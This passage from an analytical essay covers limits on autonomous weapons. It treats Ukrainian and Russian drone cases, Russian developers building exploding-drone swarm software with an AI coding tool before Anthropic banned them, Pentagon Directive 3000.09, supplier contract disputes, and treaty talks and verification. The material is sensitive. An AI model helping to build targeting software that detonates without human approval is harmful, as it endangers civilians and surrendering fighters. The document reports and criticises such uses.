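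Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that accountability is hard to establish in such cases because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", while international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. This argument is more convincing for Bakhmut than for Zaporizhzhia, where somebody chose to send explosives to a petrol station. A court could judge that decision without knowing what the software did in the last few seconds.

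### The developers who used Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had banned a group of Russian developers who were using its AI to write software for a swarm of exploding drones. The project, called "DronDoc" or "Serafim", began in mid-May. The developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and test the software that let the drones share information, steer to a target by camera and give the order to detonate. A small language model on board was to decide whether a drone should attack, observe or return to base.

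The software could select targets, including from a class labelled "person", and detonate without human approval. The developers had trained its recognition model on combat footage from Ukraine. They divided what it recognised into "enemy" and "friendly", and listed Russian systems as friendly. Anthropic mentions no category for civilians or people surrendering. If there was none, the only restraint on target type protected the developers' own side.

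Anthropic found no sign that the swarm had flown in combat. The developers tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code on to real circuit boards. Anthropic believes they were a small freelance team with ties to a regional university, not a state body. They said they were funded by the Russian defence ministry and the Advanced Research Foundation, but Anthropic could not verify this. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) likens the foundation to DARPA.

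Anthropic's account of the case doesn't mention the Zaporizhzhia strike, and no public evidence connects the two. The timing gives little reason to suspect a connection, since Ukraine believes Russia was already testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia in May, the month these developers started work.

Only Anthropic has seen the sessions, so this evidence also comes from a single party. Anthropic has an interest in showing that it catches misuse, but it gains nothing from admitting that customers spent weeks building a weapon with its product, so the basic facts are probably reliable.

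### Limits of place and time

The four limits in the table can each restrain a weapon, and an army that drops one relies more heavily on the others.

| | Place | Time | Type of object | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakhmut test | Area chosen before launch | None reported | None | Before launch only |
| Zaporizhzhia strike | A petrol station | None reported | Trained types, such as propane tanks | Before launch only |
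| DronDoc software | Set for each mission, as far as is known | None reported | "Enemy" classes, including people | Not needed to detonate |
| Homing drone | Wherever the pilot flies it | Seconds after the link fails | The object the pilot picked | For each target |

Software can enforce limits on place and time fairly easily, but limits on place usually rely on satellite navigation, which jamming can block. A drone that compares the ground below with stored pictures, as the Molniya apparently did, can stay in its area without satellites. The technology that lets a weapon work without its operator can therefore also help keep it within its limits.

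A time limit matters because what the user knows about an area goes out of date. Suppose scouts have confirmed that an area is free of civilians, and that afterwards one wanders in every ten hours on average, independently of the others. The chance that nobody enters during *t* hours is e^(−*t*/10), which is about 95% for half an hour and about 30% for twelve hours. Doubling the size of the area would roughly double the rate at which people enter, so a drone with a larger area needs a shorter limit. A quadcopter's battery usually limits it to well under an hour, which makes it much safer in this respect than a landmine.

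Neither limit protects people who were in the area from the start. The law may already require such limits, and the area limit in the Bakhmut test was probably close to the legal minimum.

A strict limit on the type of object a weapon may attack can sometimes replace human approval. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each strike. The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could cause more deaths than it prevents. The drones have nobody on board, so the interceptor does not have to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

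### Ukraine's rules on human approval

UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage. The same article says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Perhaps the ministry has a prohibition but no detailed rules for applying it.

The most detailed public text is Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a set of guidelines for Ukraine's forces from an organisation that promotes the law of war among armed groups and armies. It recommends these limits for autonomous systems:

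- People keep "meaningful human control" over both the choice of target and the moment of attack.
- Crews do not use the systems in densely populated areas, except in cases of imperative military necessity.
- Crews use them only where they know how many civilians are present, can watch the area continuously and can intervene.
- A system that loses its link switches to a safe mode, by returning, shutting down or disabling itself.

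Some of this, especially the last point, goes beyond what the law clearly requires. Under jamming, the last point also puts the attacker at the greatest disadvantage, because the enemy can end an attack by cutting the link.

The guidelines define autonomous systems much as the ICRC does, but then recommend human control over the steps that make a system autonomous. The checklist for crews is clearer. It leaves the final decision to the operator, so a drone in "Terminator mode" could not pass it. But the guidelines are not binding, and a superior commander may authorise a launch with items unconfirmed. One officer can therefore waive human approval, whereas Arkin wanted two people to confirm any override that let a weapon fire.

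There seems to be no public count of how often Ukrainian units follow the guidelines or the ministry's rule. The Bakhmut test is not evidence of a breach, because it came before the guidelines and possibly before the rule. A statement by Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, is more telling. According to Meduza, he said Ukraine's forces are testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets by themselves. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. They appear to conflict with a ban on fully autonomous operation, unless the ban exempts tests or covers only attacks on people.

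Senior officials are also pressing for more autonomy. In April 2026 Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, called for drones that identify targets independently, as Cyber Daily's *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment* (2026) reports. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can. A senior Israeli officer cited the same kind of threat as the reason for loosening the casualty limit in Gaza.

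Even a government that wanted to check compliance would find it difficult. Geneva Call recommends that crews store the video, flight data and commands from every mission, and those records could show whether a person approved a strike. But a drone without a link sends nothing back, and any recording on board is likely to be destroyed when the drone explodes. The public knows something about the Russian drones' target types only because several drones failed to detonate and nobody had encrypted their computers.

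## Who can loosen the limits: the Pentagon directive, supplier contracts and treaty talks

Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous operation comes from its defence ministry, so the ministry can presumably relax it. The same is true of most US limits on autonomous weapons, including the rules of engagement that successive administrations have tightened and loosened. A supplier's contract, an act of Congress or a treaty would give somebody outside the armed forces a say. Internal military rules, contracts, statutes and treaties differ in who can undo them, how fast, and whether anyone else would find out.

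### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, weapon designers were asking by 2009 how much autonomy the Pentagon would allow, and the Pentagon answered with the first version of the directive in November 2012. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023.

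The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not set a standard for "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government said the right level can vary with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon.

As CNAS points out, the Pentagon directive does not require a person to approve each attack, or even to watch and be able to stop it. Judgement exercised before launch could satisfy the directive for a weapon like CAPTOR, a naval mine that the United States fielded in 1979. The mine lay in deep water and released a torpedo at any submarine whose sound matched its target profile. Nobody approved the individual shots, but people had chosen a place with no civilian objects, the mine did not attack surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew to keep away.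 An order that a person must approve every strike is therefore stricter than US policy and, on some readings, stricter than the law.

The directive's main safeguard is a senior review. Before formal development begins, three high-ranking officials must approve most weapons that would select their own targets, and senior officials must approve them again before fielding. Supervised defences that protect bases, ships and vehicles from incoming attacks are exempt if they fire at objects rather than people. The directive doesn't ban weapons that select people as targets, but they must go through the review.

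The deputy secretary of defense can waive the directive's review in cases of urgent military need. The weapon must still pass a legal review, but the waiver removes the scrutiny that goes beyond this legal minimum. Officials are most likely to want a waiver during a war, when the new weapon is also most likely to be used around people.

The Pentagon has sometimes been more cautious than the directive requires. In the 1990s it developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could travel 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. The weapon passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared unintended attacks as the search area and flight time grew. A data link would have let an operator step in, but also raised the cost and created new weaknesses. This restraint depended entirely on those leaders' judgment, and their successors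 could have decided otherwise.

### Definitions and the new command

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, so the Pentagon's definition of "semi-autonomous" affects which weapons are reviewed. The CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small munitions over an area of up to 1,500 by 500 feet, and each one finds and attacks an armoured vehicle by itself. The Pentagon considers such weapons semi-autonomous because a person chose the group of vehicles, but the ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions like these as autonomous weapons. If officials stretched "group" to mean every vehicle in a district, they could exempt a weapon from the review without changing the weapon or the procedure.

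The Pentagon can revise the directive with a signature. Under a law passed in 2023, it must tell Congress about any change within 30 days, but it does not need Congress's consent. The 2023 review process was still in place in mid-2026, when a Senate committee proposed to write it into law. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

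Officials now have more reason to want quick approvals. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command would have "service-like authorities" and that the Pentagon wants to establish it by 1 October 2027. A memo of 30 November set deadlines of the end of December for consulting Congress about those powers and 7 January for nominating a commander. According to the memo, if Congress does not legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

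The command does not in itself loosen the directive. A single headquarters might make the reviews more consistent, since its staff would see the same problems in many weapons. But its mission is to build and adapt unmanned weapons quickly, and its commander will probably regard a slow review as an obstacle.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its two exceptions.

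Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence, but argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to control them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to improve the models' reliability. He did not object to weapons that leave the final decision to a person. The exceptions also did not stop US forces from using Claude within Maven to help plan strikes on Iran.

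The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It wanted permission for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed about who should have the power to refuse later uses, and not yet about a particular weapon.

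On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage US systems. The formal designation followed in early March. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes.

The courts reached different interim results. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, blocked Trump's order and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably broken the law by punishing Anthropic for publicising the dispute, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's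 control over its AI supply during a war than to the company's financial losses. So that April Anthropic remained barred from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. Later decisions may have changed this.

Neither ruling gave a supplier the right to keep its limits. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude and find a less restrictive supplier, but objected to the punishment that went with it.

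### Who should set limits on a supplier's product

The case for "any lawful use" is partly democratic. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Anthropic's board. A company that decides which lawful operations its customer may carry out helps set military policy without answering for the result. The case is also practical, because an army cannot plan around software whose supplier may dispute a use halfway through an operation. Terms such as "fully autonomous" invite such disputes because the ICRC and the Pentagon classify the same bomb differently.

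Supporters of supplier limits can answer that nobody has to sell a product for a use that isn't safe. Anthropic presumably knew more than its customer about how often Claude made mistakes, so its warning about reliability deserved attention even from people who reject its authority over policy. The Pentagon was also free to buy from someone else. And the government can change the policies it promises to follow, but it needs the supplier's agreement to change the supplier's terms.

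Anthropic's argument that its models are not reliable enough is stronger than any claim to decide military policy, but it would no longer hold if they became so. The democratic argument is also strong, though it justifies an army's choice of supplier better than it justifies punishing a supplier the army drops. A contract that permits "any lawful use" leaves all restraint beyond the law to the customer.

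OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It published a clause that allows all lawful purposes but bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause may forbid very little, though it sounds close to Anthropic's exception, because the directive does not require a person to approve or supervise every attack. OpenAI argued that the agreement refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, which would protect it from later revisions. That would not make the original rules stricter.

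OpenAI's other safeguard may matter more in practice. It planned to supply its models only through the cloud, so the Pentagon could not install them on a drone that has to work without a connection. Such a drone could not use the models once jamming starts, however anyone reads the contract. The models could still help choose targets before launch.

A limit set by a supplier lasts only as long as the customer needs that supplier. Four companies insisting on the same exception would have been much harder to replace than one.

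### The Senate committee's provisions

A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, with a section on autonomous weapons drawn largely from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the main requirements:

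- Operators can supervise the weapon, intervene and end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms let them take manual control.
- The weapon keeps records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- It complies with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.
- The Pentagon keeps the 2023 review process, now as a matter of law, with set criteria for testing.
- A central repository collects reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

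The draft would also forbid autonomous systems and AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It is otherwise fairly favorable to autonomy and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The reference to rules of engagement matters for restraint beyond the law because it would require a machine, by statute, to obey whatever casualty limit its commander had set. The law would protect that limit against faulty software, but the commander could still raise it.

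The records would also make accounts of disputed cases, such as the second Patriot shootdown, easier to check. A near-miss repository could reveal a fault like Patriot's before it killed anyone, if units reported honestly.

The draft assigns the testing to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but the department's own budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Even if Congress passed every requirement, few people might be left to check the weapons, much as the centre for civilian protection can remain in law with hardly any staff.

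Committee approval is also an early stage. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December 2026, so these provisions were not yet law. They will take effect only if they remain in the final text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

### The ICRC's proposed bans

A treaty could bind armies that have no directive and no cautious supplier. The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose workings and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The treaty would also prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly.

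The ban on unpredictable weapons would mostly clarify existing law. IHL already prohibits weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, and the ICRC thinks this may include weapons whose software keeps learning after launch. The ban on targeting people would change the law more. Under the proposed treaty, a soldier could still shoot an enemy rifleman in a trench, or steer a drone at him, but could not send an autonomous weapon to find and attack him.

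The ICRC defends the ban partly as a way to obey existing law, since a fighter can surrender or collapse between activation and attack. But the ban would apply even to a machine that could recognise surrender perfectly, so it would turn extra restraint into a legal duty. It would also avoid the dispute between Goodman and his critics. Nobody would have to decide whether killing the rifleman was necessary, because the machine would not be allowed to select him. Even Wood's machine that shoots at the legs would apparently be illegal.

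Like a rule that a person must approve every strike, the ban would cost an army most under jamming.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limits on the types of target, on how long and how widely they operate, and on the number of strikes. The weapons could operate only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, a rule that also goes beyond IHL. People would have to supervise them effectively and be able to switch them off, or the weapons would have to destroy or neutralise themselves where necessary.

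These limits resemble much of what armies have done until recently. According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and an operator can nearly always intervene. Mines are an exception. A treaty requiring the usual practice would therefore have changed little for most armies a few years ago, but it would change more now that drones search for trucks and soldiers.

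The two cases from Ukraine show what each rule would add. If the developer's account is right, the Bakhmut test would have breached the ban on targeting people. The Zaporizhzhia strike might not have breached that ban, but sending the drone into a city would have breached the limit on use in places with civilians.

Some of the ban's boundaries would need more work. The ban does not cover a machine that attacks a tank and kills the crew, because the target is the tank. A soldier on a motorcycle is harder to classify. If a target profile for motorcycles counted as a profile for objects, an army could hunt individual soldiers without breaking the ban.

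The ICRC argues that states have agreed to limit weapons before. In 1868 they renounced certain exploding bullets, and in 1995 they banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. They first restricted anti-personnel mines and later banned them completely. The laser ban is the most encouraging precedent because it prohibited a weapon that armies could build. But armies had other ways to fight at the same range, and they may find it harder to replace a drone that works under jamming.

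### What the Geneva conference decided

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". By September 2026 more than 70 states had backed that work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

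The experts' text, which AFP described as a first step towards treaty talks, calls for responsible human command and for suitable limits on targets, duration, area and scale. It also says users should be able to stop a weapon where feasible, but it presents all of these as measures for complying with existing law. The ICRC complained that the experts had confirmed general principles without agreeing on what to prohibit, and that the text no longer included even the widely supported ban on unpredictable weapons. These details come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), which also compares the plans states took to the review conference in Geneva that began on 16 November.

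Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a binding protocol, with 25 days of meetings in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year's session. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that states could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Both advantages are real, but being easy to update would also make the document easy to weaken.

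Support for a treaty was broad. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the convention's members to start negotiating an instrument. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained.

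The General Assembly can decide by majority, but the convention's members decide by consensus, so one state can block the rest. Some formal meetings had to be cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Diplomats then argued over a few words through the last night, until after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

They agreed that the experts should spend the next two years producing an instrument and report in 2028. The countries settled on the word "elaborate" because some had objected to "negotiate", the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP. The experts must recommend in their report whether the instrument should be binding. They will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and must also agree by consensus.

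Thöni called this a significant achievement. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a significant step forward (statement reproduced in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

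The new mandate is a modest advance, since the experts will now draft an instrument instead of a list of elements. But a state that wants no treaty can still block a recommendation in 2028 as easily as it blocked the word "negotiate". Some observers therefore suggest a process outside the convention. That route produced the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, but the United States and Russia joined neither.

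### How each limit could end

| Limit | Who can undo it | How fast | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon leaders | As fast as they can sign a revision or waiver | Congress, within 30 days of a revision |
| Supplier's terms | The supplier, or a customer who switches | Hours, if a rival is ready | The two parties, unless one speaks out |
| Statute | Congress and the president | Usually months | The public |
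| Protocol to the convention | Each state, for itself | A year's notice, or longer in wartime | Every other party |

A protocol is the slowest of the four to undo because, under the convention, a state that is fighting when its year's notice runs out remains bound until the conflict ends. A government that feels threatened can still leave in advance. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the danger from Russia. Israeli commanders responded to an existential threat by loosening a casualty limit at once, whereas these governments went through parliamentary votes and a six-month notice period, with their neighbours watching. The treaty process was clearly more open, even though the limit ended in each case.

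The table covers only open changes. A state could also stay in a treaty and quietly load different software.

### Whether outsiders could check the software

Inspectors can count missiles or measure a warhead, but they may not be able to tell from a drone's hardware whether it picks its own targets. A drone that homes in on a truck its pilot has picked can carry the same camera, computer and explosive as one that picks the truck itself. The difference may be a few lines of code that make the first drone wait for a person to pick the target.

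Some limits can be checked by inspecting the hardware. The cluster-munitions treaty's exemption for weapons with fewer than ten submunitions is easy to check, because an inspector can count them. A small battery limits how long a drone can search, and a drone without an antenna cannot receive approval by radio. Features like these would be a good starting point for treaty limits that outsiders can verify. But physical checks cannot show whether a weapon is designed to target people, because the same camera can be used to recognise both trucks and people.

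Few armies would let inspectors read a weapon's software, since an enemy who learned how the weapon recognises targets could work out how to fool it. A more acceptable method uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. A state could deposit the hash of its approved software with a treaty body, whose inspectors would later check that the software in sample weapons produced the same hash.

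Suppose a state secretly removed the limits from 5% of a large stock of drones. If inspectors checked the software hashes of 60 drones chosen at random, they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one altered drone. This assumes that the state shows them its whole stock and that the drones report their own software accurately. The state could also change the software on every drone the day after the inspectors left. A matching hash shows only that the file is the approved one, so somebody trustworthy must already have tested what that file does.

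Testing a drone in front of inspectors has a similar weakness. Volkswagen sold millions of cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. A weapon's software could apply its limits only during inspections, and a state at war would have a stronger motive to cheat than a carmaker.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, proposed in 2013 that states verify human control through records of each attack. The weapon's owner would store a record of what the operator saw and did, and send a hash of it to a treaty body. If investigators later questioned a strike, the owner could open that one record, and the hash would show whether anyone had altered it since. This would reveal far less than handing over the code. It would work best for weapons that keep a link to their operator, since a drone that cuts its link and explodes may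 leave no record. If the owner didn't report an attack, investigators would need evidence from the ground to know that a record was missing.

Much of that evidence would come from the enemy, as it did with the Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia, so an army that wanted to hide a breach would encrypt its drones' computers.
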